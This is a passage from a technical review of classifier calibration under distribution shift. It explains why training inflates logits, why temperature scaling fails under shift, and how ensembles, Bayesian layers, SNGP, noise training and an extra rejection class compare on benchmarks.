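| Images and network | Score | Shift detection | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | Confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | Feature distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | Confidence | 0.519 | 0.620 |
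| Skin, VGG-16 | Feature distance | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | Confidence | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | Feature distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG-16 | Confidence | 0.524 | 0.624 |
| Breast, VGG-16 | Feature distance | 0.725 | 0.522 |

Confidence was nearly useless for detecting the artefacts, with an AUROC of 0.493. The artefacts did not lower confidence overall, but this result does not show that they usually raised it. Feature distance detected them much better. Anthony and Kamnitsas calculated it from an early layer, where simple visual patterns such as ruler marks are easiest to find.

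Confidence detected errors better than feature distance in all four settings. The difference was small for skin images on ResNet-18 (0.640 against 0.621) and larger for breast images, where feature distance was barely better than guessing.

Even the AUROC for error detection can be too favourable. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded low-confidence predictions, accuracy improved, but the share of images with artefacts such as rulers hardly changed. Among the remaining images with artefacts, a larger proportion were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. The AUROC counts these diagnoses as successes, although the network would probably fail if rulers appeared with different conditions at another hospital.

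Discarding images by feature distance instead removed more of those with artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than before. Filtering first by feature distance and then by confidence worked best. The remaining predictions were more accurate and less influenced by artefacts, but this approach rejected more images.

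## Overconfidence learned in training, and why recalibration does not carry over

A classifier can be overconfident even on data that resemble its training set, because training tends to make its logits larger than its accuracy on new examples justifies. Engineers usually correct this after training with a constant fitted on similar data. The constant works well on such data, but it can be wrong once the distribution shifts.

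### Why training enlarges the logits

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example depends only on its margin *m*, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. A positive margin means the classifier is right. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by *s* multiplies every margin by *s*, and the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−*sm*)). In the table, all the training examples have a margin of 1. Among the new examples, one in ten has a margin of −1 instead.

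| Scale *s* | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 |

The scale changes no prediction, so accuracy is the same in every row. The training loss always falls as the scale grows. On the new examples, large logits increase the loss from each error, and the loss is lowest at *s* = 2.2, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9. Training does not settle at this scale because the model makes no errors on the training set, so the loss never penalises a larger scale.

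*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) states the general result for linear classifiers. If the classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, the cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. In practice, training stops after a finite time, so the final size of the logits depends partly on when it stops.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100 became more accurate but worse calibrated late in training. Its test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its test loss rose. The entropy of its predictions declined steadily, and the temperature needed to correct them kept rising.

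The resulting logits can be very large. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a study of how to protect classifiers from copying, measured the gap between the two highest logits. The median gap was 5.5 for a CIFAR-100 network and 14.4 for a CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 network's median confidence was above 0.99999. Such confidence may be largely justified on familiar images, but it would stay high even if a shift shrank the logits considerably.

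### Weight decay, early stopping, label smoothing and logit limits

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In the example above, a penalty of λ*s*²/2 gives the training loss a minimum at *s* = 3.4 (confidence 0.97) for λ = 0.01 and at *s* = 1.6 (confidence 0.84) for λ = 0.1. Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the level that gave the best accuracy. Developers who tune it for accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little for good calibration.

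Early stopping ends training before the logits grow as large, but it can reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of a large residual network pretrained for different lengths of time. The version pretrained for longer had a lower classification error than the other (17.6 per cent against 23.2 per cent) but a higher ECE (0.028 against 0.019).

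Label smoothing changes the targets. Instead of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the network learns to predict

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the targets are 0.955 and 0.005. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.955/0.005) = 5.25, and a larger gap increases the loss.

Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. But after temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had lowered confidence in general without making it follow accuracy more closely.

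Roschewitz and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion for natural shifts. Among networks that were not recalibrated after training, the best calibrated under shift were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. The researchers concluded that developers who recalibrate after training do not need such methods.

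A direct limit on the logits also stops their growth. If all logits must lie between −2 and 2, the confidence of a ten-class network cannot exceed 0.858. But training can still push confidence towards that maximum on nearly every familiar image. The network would then be underconfident on images it classifies with 99 per cent accuracy, and could still be far too confident on shifted images it classifies with 40 per cent accuracy.

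### Inflated logits in rare classes

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) show in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* that training distorts the logits of rare classes more than those of common ones. They study linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network, on two classes with normally distributed features. The features have so many dimensions that a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly.

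In this setting, the margins of new examples follow a normal distribution. The margins of training examples follow the same distribution, except that fitting lifts every value below a threshold κ up to κ:

$$m_{\text{train}} = \max(\kappa,\, m_{\text{new}}).$$

As an invented example, suppose κ is 1 and new examples have an average margin of 2.5 in the common class and 0.5 in the rare one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Fitting lifts 7 per cent of the common training examples and 69 per cent of the rare ones. The classifier makes no errors on the training set, but it misclassifies 0.6 per cent of new common examples and 31 per cent of new rare ones. The effect is larger for the rare class because the classifier can distort the margins only by a limited total amount, and lifting a small class uses little of it.

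Lyu and colleagues found the predicted pattern in cell data, image features and film reviews. In simulations, greater imbalance also made the predicted probabilities more inflated, even after they moved the decision boundary to equalise the error rates of the two classes. They prove that the mean squared error of the probabilities grows with imbalance, but their evidence that calibration error also grows comes from simulations.

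Su and colleagues suggest that this mechanism explains overconfidence on unseen subtypes, but it is at best an analogy for their results. They say under-represented groups become overconfident without losing accuracy, but in the theory accuracy falls most for the rare class. The theory also concerns rare classes, not rare varieties within a class, and an unseen subtype has no training examples whose logits could be inflated.

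### From the networks of 2017 to current pretrained models

Guo and colleagues established the view that modern networks are overconfident. They contrasted their results with a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer design from 1998 reached 55 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 0.05, while a 110-layer residual network reached 72 per cent with an ECE of 0.17. Greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation and less weight decay all went with worse calibration, although the researchers did not claim to have proved that these caused it.

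Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the trend had not continued. Some of the most accurate models, particularly vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a design that uses neither convolution nor attention, were also among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly than other models' under corruption. On clean images, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same design, but under strong corruption they were usually better calibrated.

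The researchers suspected that architecture was responsible, because the amount of pretraining data made little difference. One residual network had an ECE of 0.018 or 0.019 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. These values are for clean ImageNet photographs, so they do not contradict Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps under natural shifts.

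In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found the opposite problem, underconfidence, in newer pretrained models, and in ConvNeXt it persisted even under severe shift. Label smoothing may be one cause, since the only model family that Minderer and colleagues reported as underconfident was also the only one trained with it.

Neither finding applies to every pretrained network. Ullah and Khojasteh's classifier for 200 kinds of object, pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on smaller images, had a median confidence of 0.9996. On four medical image collections, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of model generation, which is the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest. So a developer cannot infer calibration on a new task from a model's age or architecture.

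### How temperature scaling works

To choose the temperature *T* by which they divide the logits, engineers minimise the cross-entropy loss on *n* labelled examples that the network did not train on:

$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

Held-out examples include errors, so this loss penalises excessive logits in a way that the training loss does not. Setting its derivative with respect to 1/*T* to zero gives

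$$\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability after scaling. At the best temperature, the average logit of the correct class equals the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. The second derivative is a sum of variances and so is never negative, which means that a simple search finds the minimum quickly. Guo and colleagues derive the same formula another way. Of all probability assignments that meet this condition, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy.

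Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference *d* on every input and is right on a share *a* of them. The condition then reduces to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}} = a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{d}{\log\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

The fitted temperature *T* makes confidence equal to accuracy on the held-out data. If *d* is 3, the uncorrected confidence is 0.953. If the network is right 81.8 per cent of the time, *T* is 2 and the corrected confidence is 0.818.

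Real logits vary between inputs, so correcting them with one constant cannot guarantee calibration at every confidence level, but it often comes close. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. Multiplying the logits by a full matrix, a more flexible correction, overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.5 per cent.

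Fitting *T* in this way also treats each label as certain. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) instead fitted temperatures to the full range of answers from many human annotators. These temperatures were about 1.3 times as high as the usual ones for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for a language task. Distribution shift may explain part of the difference for language, because Dogah fitted the higher temperatures to sentence pairs known to be ambiguous and the usual ones to a separate validation set.

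### Why the fitted temperature fails under shift

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. If the network in the example moves to new conditions where accuracy drops to 60 per cent but the logit difference stays at 3, its confidence is still 0.818, which is now 22 points too high. The correct temperature would be 3/log(0.6/0.4) = 7.4, but using it everywhere would also lower confidence to 0.60 on familiar inputs, where accuracy is still 81.8 per cent.

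The old temperature would remain correct only if the shift reduced the logit difference from 3 to 0.81. Some shifts shrink the logits, but the fitting procedure does not ensure that they shrink by the right amount.

Minderer and colleagues found that the best temperature usually rose with the severity of corruption. Lehmann and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on clean images left the satellite encoders' average ECE under moderate cloud practically unchanged, at 0.403 instead of 0.400.

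Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on shifted inputs as well. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, recalibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs increased ConvNeXt's calibration error on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, and EVA's even on the much milder ImageNet-V2. The older ResNet and vision transformer still benefited on both datasets. More flexible corrections did better than temperature scaling on familiar photographs, but their advantage shrank as the shift grew.

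### Recalibrating with labelled data from the new conditions

If engineers have labelled examples from the new conditions, they can refit the temperature. A small sample may be enough because they are fitting only one number, but the result will be less precise. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so an error of 10 points in the corrected confidence would not be unusual.

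The new temperature is valid only if the sample is representative and conditions do not change. A system that receives both familiar and shifted inputs must also determine which temperature to apply to each, as with Su and colleagues' unseen subtypes.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot provide

Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions show how confidence has changed, but not accuracy. In *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021) tested whether the change in average confidence could reveal the loss of accuracy. They altered CIFAR-10 images in two ways, by adding noise and by fading them towards a uniform colour.

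| Network | Average confidence | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.863 | 24.7% | 47.4% |
| Deep Layer Aggregation | 0.845 | 10.6% | 51.6% |

The two changes could produce the same average confidence at very different accuracies, so no rule based on average confidence alone could choose the right temperature for both. A digit classifier even approached 100 per cent confidence as its images turned into noise. Qadeer and colleagues concluded that using patterns in confidence to retune the temperature was very unlikely to work.

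Recalibration without new labels therefore needs an assumption about what has changed. If they assume covariate shift, engineers can reuse the old labelled examples, weighting each one's loss by how much more common such inputs have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose a calibration set contains 90 per cent day images, with an accuracy of 0.95, and 10 per cent night images, with an accuracy of 0.70. Overall accuracy is 0.925. If the system will receive equal numbers of both, each day image gets a weight of 0.56 and each night image a weight of 5. The weighted accuracy is 0.825, the right target for the new conditions. An auxiliary model that distinguishes old inputs from new ones can estimate the weights without labels.

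The estimate becomes unreliable when a few examples carry most of the weight, and the method fails if the old data contain no night images. Su and colleagues mention reweighting as a common remedy for miscalibration under shift, but a calibration set of familiar subtypes has no examples of unseen subtypes to weight more heavily.

Label shift requires a different assumption, that the class frequencies have changed but each class still looks the same. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that scores calibrated to the class frequencies in training become biased when those frequencies change. The bias can differ between groups of people if the frequencies change more in one group than another.

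For two classes, the correction adds a constant to the logit difference. If 10 per cent of patients had a disease in the training data and 30 per cent have it at a new hospital, the odds of disease are 3.86 times as high. The constant is therefore log 3.86 = 1.35, which turns a predicted probability of 0.40 into 0.72. Engineers can estimate the new frequency without labels. If the classifier detects 80 per cent of ill patients, wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy ones and now flags 31 per cent of all patients, the frequency must be 30 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31.

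This calculation is unreliable if the hospital's scanner also changes the images, because the rates of 80 and 10 per cent may no longer hold. Such combined changes are common. In four of the eight tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, class frequencies changed along with the equipment, the location, the population or the type of image.

### Preparing for unknown conditions

Developers often have no data from the new conditions. One option is to fit the temperature on randomly altered validation images, but Roschewitz and colleagues note that this helps only as far as the alterations resemble the real shift. Another is to collect data from several environments and learn to predict the right temperature for each. They call this highly impractical because those environments would have to represent future ones reliably.

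Training methods can also try to reduce overconfidence in advance. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) assumes that shifts mostly alter fine detail in images. Its method filters out some of that detail during training, so the network relies on it less, and adjusts the training steps to protect calibration on familiar images. It reduced calibration error by 40 per cent on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with varied staining. The assumption fits changes in staining or image noise better than it fits a new breed of dog, which may differ in overall shape.

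For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues had the most success with a simpler approach. They added a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the recalibration data. This improved calibration under natural shifts with every correction method they tried, and recent methods designed specifically for shift were not necessarily better. The texture images presumably push the correction towards lower confidence, which would also explain why better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images.

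## Ensembles, Bayesian models and models that track distance from the data

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it cannot lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without also lowering it on familiar ones. Other remedies are meant to make the correction depend on the input by averaging several networks, accounting for uncertainty about a network's weights, measuring distance from the training data, or adding unfamiliar examples to training.

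### Averaging networks that disagree

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks that have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so they may disagree there. When they do, the averaged probability is spread over several classes.

When five networks choose between two classes with a confidence of 0.99 each, their average confidence in the majority class is 0.598 if they split three to two and 0.794 if they split four to one. If all five agree, the average stays at 0.99, even if they are all wrong. An ensemble therefore does not help with errors that its members share, for example if all of them have learned to treat a ruler in a skin image as a sign of disease.

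An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they choose different classes. Accuracy usually rises because some of the members' errors cancel. Both changes reduce overconfidence, but they can also make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident.

The main drawback of ensembles is that ten networks need ten times the training, storage and computation of one. Ovadia and colleagues used ten members in their main comparison and found that five provided most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 still improved slightly. Monte Carlo dropout needs less storage because it uses a single network. For each image, it averages many predictions (128 in their experiments), each made with a different random selection of units switched off.

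### A Bayesian last layer

Bayesian methods replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution over the values that fit the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies whether this prevents the extreme confidence that the scaling theorem predicts. It finds that for two classes, a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below a fixed limit.

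Let *m* be the mean logit difference between the two classes and *v* its variance under the distribution of weights. Averaging the predicted probability over that distribution gives approximately

$$\text{confidence} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The square root acts as a temperature that varies by input and is high where uncertainty in the weights makes the logits uncertain. Dividing by it does not change the sign of *m*, so the predicted class stays the same.

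In the earlier example of a network with one hidden unit, the logit difference *d* was *x* − 2, so it grew steadily with the measurement *x*. If the weight on that unit instead has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the logit difference has mean *m* = *d* and variance *v* = 0.5*d*².

| *x* | *d* | Confidence with a fixed weight | Confidence with a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.714 |
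| 7 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.887 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.900 |
| 22 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.904 |

For large *d*, both the numerator and the square root grow in proportion to *d*, so confidence approaches 0.905. The distribution prevents confidence from approaching 1, but confidence still rises with distance and is higher at 22 than anywhere in the training range of 0 to 4.

A larger variance lowers the limit on confidence, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. With a variance of 5, confidence never exceeds 0.67, and at *x* = 4, the edge of the training data, it falls from 0.88 to 0.66.

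For last layers with many weights, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence on a scaled input tends to a value no higher than

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ contains the mean weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. This bound is always below 1 but may be too close to 1 to be useful. If $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is 10 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, it differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion.

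The researchers used a Laplace approximation to obtain the distribution. The approximation is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights and wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss. It requires no retraining. For a CIFAR-10 network, fitting the distribution took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Using a distribution over the weights of all layers increased the prediction time to between 100 and 151 seconds.

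The width of the distribution also depends on a setting that the developer chooses. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to give high probabilities to the correct labels of held-out images and low confidence on random noise, so the method relies partly on an example of unfamiliar input.

On a task with two CIFAR-10 classes, the last-layer method lowered confidence from 0.989 to 0.506 on noise images scaled by 100, close to the ideal 0.5. But it also lowered confidence on ordinary test images from 0.963 to 0.764. The method does not change the predicted classes, so a network that was calibrated beforehand would be underconfident by about 20 points afterwards.

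The proof covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. The ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise scaled by 2,000 fell from 0.987 to 0.174, but the digit network's fell only from 1.000 to 0.999. A distribution over all layers lowered the digit network's confidence to 0.556. The benefit was small on ordinary unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 0.625 to 0.459, but the AUROC for detecting them rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

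A Bayesian last layer also cannot correct feature overlap, because *m* and *v* depend only on the features that reach it.

### Gaussian processes and features that preserve distance

A Gaussian process bases its predictions on how similar an input is to the training examples. If the similarity measure falls to zero with distance, then far from the data the mean logits return to zero and their variance rises to a fixed maximum. The model then gives every class equal probability, as the radial basis function networks described earlier do.

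Suppose a two-class Gaussian process has one training example, where the logit difference is 4. The similarity at distance *r* is $e^{-r^2/2}$, and the variance far from the example is 4. The formula for the Bayesian last layer then gives a confidence of 0.98 at the example, 0.85 at a distance of 1, 0.58 at 2 and 0.51 at 3. The mean logit difference shrinks toward zero with distance here, whereas in the Bayesian last layer it keeps growing along with its uncertainty.

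Gaussian processes are hard to apply directly to images, so researchers usually put one on top of a neural network, where it measures distance between feature vectors. This works only if the network keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu et al., 2020) addresses this with the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines a Gaussian-process output layer with a constraint on the hidden layers.

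The constraint, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It suits residual networks, in which each block adds a correction *g*(*x*) to its input *x*. If *g* multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most *c*, with *c* below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*. Two different inputs therefore cannot have the same features. However, the guarantee weakens with depth. With *c* = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

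An exact Gaussian process compares each input with every training example, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP therefore uses an approximation based on random features. According to *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), the features are $\phi(x) = \cos(W f(x) + b)$, where $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector and *W* and *b* are random and fixed. Each logit has the variance

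$$v(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\,(\Psi^{\top}\Psi + I)^{-1}\,\phi(x),$$

where Ψ contains the random features of the training inputs and *I* is the identity matrix. The variance is small in directions that many training inputs share and large in directions that few of them cover. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the mean logits also stay within fixed limits, however far the input is scaled.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that SNGP matches the calibration and shift detection of a deep ensemble with little more computation than one network needs. It also notes that a single SNGP network does not capture the uncertainty that comes from very different sets of weights fitting the training data equally well. An ensemble captures some of this uncertainty through disagreement between its members.

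Distance from the data is also an imperfect guide to how unfamiliar an image is. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that the distance between raw inputs may have little to do with how much they differ in meaning, although training can make distances between features more meaningful. Changing the brightness of a dog photograph may move it further in pixel space than replacing the dog with an unfamiliar breed. Preserving input distances does not correct this mismatch, so SNGP seems better suited to extreme values and feature overlap than to unseen subtypes.

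A Gaussian-process output layer gave uneven results without the constraint on distances. When Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks with such a layer, the CIFAR-10 version had a confidence of 0.565 on scaled noise, far below the ordinary network's 0.987 but well above 0.10. It was less confident than the ordinary network on house numbers and slightly more confident on photographs of classrooms.

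### Training on noise images

Hein and colleagues fill half of each training batch with artificial noise images to penalise high confidence outside the training distribution. They create some by shuffling the pixels of training images and others by drawing random pixel values, then blur them and stretch their contrast. The network learns to predict the usual labels for real images and equal class probabilities for noise.

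In the simpler version, the network can still be very confident about images that differ slightly from the noise it has seen. A stronger version therefore looks for the worst case near each noise image *z*:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The inner search can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it makes training much slower because every batch requires 40 search steps. The table gives mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

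| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images | Worst case near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Both versions worked very well on noise and carried over to house numbers, without increasing the error rate on CIFAR-10. They had no effect on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. Training on noise is therefore a poor guide to how a network will treat a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object.

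The scaling theorem still applies because the architecture is the same. Training with the worst-case search raised the median scaling factor needed for the CIFAR-10 network to reach 99.9 per cent confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9.

Outlier exposure is a similar method that uses real photographs instead of noise. It can cover a wider range of unfamiliar content, but the developer has to find suitable photographs.

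### An extra class that wins far from the data

Another way to use unfamiliar images is to give the network an additional class for them. An ordinary extra class does not solve the scaling problem, because its logit grows linearly like the others and one of theirs may grow faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, instead calculate its logit from squared features:

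$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0,$$

where $h_j(x)$ are the features entering the last layer. If the features grow without limit, this logit eventually exceeds all the others. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, under a mild condition, this happens for almost any input scaled far enough. Their method, PreLoad, learns the weights of the extra class from 300,000 unrelated images.

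The guarantee does not determine how soon the extra class takes over. In the one-unit network, suppose the logits are *d* for "ill", 0 for "well" and 0.1*d*² − 5 for the extra class. At *x* = 22, where *d* is 20, the extra class has a logit of 35 and takes nearly all the probability. But it overtakes "ill" only at about *x* = 15.7, and at *x* = 7 and *x* = 12 the network still predicts "ill" with a confidence of 0.993. The crossover point depends on the learned weights, and so on the images used to train the extra class.

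Rashid and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar inputs that each method accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. PreLoad accepted no noise inputs scaled by 10,000 on any of five datasets, while ordinary networks accepted at least 99 per cent. The table shows which part of the method matters on ordinary unfamiliar images, though two of the six test sets in its averages consist of noise.

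| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% |

On realistic images, PreLoad and the ordinary extra class did about equally well, so the squared features add hardly any protection there, although they do add protection far from the data. The improvement on realistic images comes from having a separate class and training it on unrelated images.

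An extra class can cause problems with corrupted images. A dog in fog still belongs to a known class, but it may resemble the unrelated images enough that the model assigns some probability to the extra class. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure had the lowest ECE, followed by a version of PreLoad that starts from a trained network. On rotated digits, that version of PreLoad had the lowest ECE beyond 30 degrees.

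### Comparisons on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the largest early comparison of remedies under corruption. Besides ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling, they tested variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns the distribution of weights during training. They also applied dropout and variational inference to the last layer alone. The table shows ECE over 80 distorted copies of each test set. On a quarter of the copies, ECE was at least as high as the upper-quartile figure.

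| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
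| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling became less effective as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the median ECE by 61 per cent but the upper quartile by only 38 per cent. The ensemble reduced them by 71 and 62 per cent, and on ImageNet it reduced both by more than two thirds. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy on distorted images, which partly explains its lower ECE.

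On CIFAR-10, neither the last-layer methods nor a Gaussian process as the last layer did better than a single network. One reason may be that these methods share one set of features, whereas each member of an ensemble learns its own. The theorem by Kristiadi and colleagues concerns inputs scaled without limit, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that a guarantee about extreme inputs need not improve calibration under blur or fog.

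Variational inference over all layers did best on rotated and shifted digits, ahead of ensembles, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to make this method work on ImageNet or with their text network.

On the advertising data, the median ECE was 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.097 for a single network, 0.113 after temperature scaling and 0.085 for dropout. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score, but dropout scored better once the researchers replaced more than 60 per cent of the categorical features.

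Even the best method can leave too many confident errors. In another experiment, networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and were then tested on a mixture of these and 60 unknown classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65 per cent of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Error detection and shift detection on ImageNet

More recently, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many more methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation. They tested each method's uncertainty score on deferral with ordinary test photographs and on shift detection with photographs from other collections, averaging the results over three training runs.

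For deferral, a single network was highly competitive, and only some of the methods that need more computation beat it. Deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals from another collection. An ensemble may therefore be worth the extra computation mainly where unfamiliar inputs are likely. If nearly all inputs resemble the training data, one network's confidence ranks its errors about as well as an ensemble's does.

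Evidential methods were among the worst on both tasks. They train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, so it can estimate its uncertainty in a single step. Their poor results suggest that a separate uncertainty output is not enough if training gives the network no reliable information about unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark did not measure calibration on corrupted images, so it cannot show whether ensembles still have the advantage under corruption that Ovadia and colleagues found.

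### Remedies for large pretrained encoders

Lehmann and colleagues tested remedies under corruption on newer and often much larger models. They kept the encoders frozen, so each remedy could change only the layer on top. Temperature scaling barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE under moderate cloud, and it raised the photograph encoders' average ECE from 0.241 to 0.251.

Each ensemble consisted of five linear layers trained on the features of one encoder, and its effect varied by encoder. Averaging the reported results over the satellite encoders gives an ECE of about 0.36 with ensembles and 0.40 without them under moderate cloud, and 0.50 and 0.56 under the heaviest cloud. For the photograph encoders, the average changed by less than 0.01 in both conditions. Under the heaviest cloud, the ensemble lowered Clay's ECE from 0.73 to about 0.58 but raised Prithvi's from 0.70 to about 0.73.

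This is a weak test of ensembles because the members were likely to make similar predictions. They all used the same features, and the cross-entropy loss of a linear layer has no separate local minima, so training tends to lead all five towards the same solution. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the ensemble members with a different optimisation method from the single layer, which may explain part of the improvement. The results show that an ensemble of linear layers on a shared encoder is not a substitute for several full networks, but they do not show how an ensemble of separately trained encoders would perform.

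The Gaussian-process layer had a larger effect, roughly halving the calibration gap under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. This implies that mean confidence at the highest severity fell from about 0.65 to about 0.40. On clean images, however, ECE tripled from 0.036 to 0.108.

This layer does not measure distance from the data in the way SNGP does. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a distance-based similarity measure, but it gave unstable results for several encoders, so they switched to a linear one. A Gaussian process with linear similarity is equivalent to a Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty depends on the length and direction of the feature vector. The frozen encoders were also not constrained to keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones.

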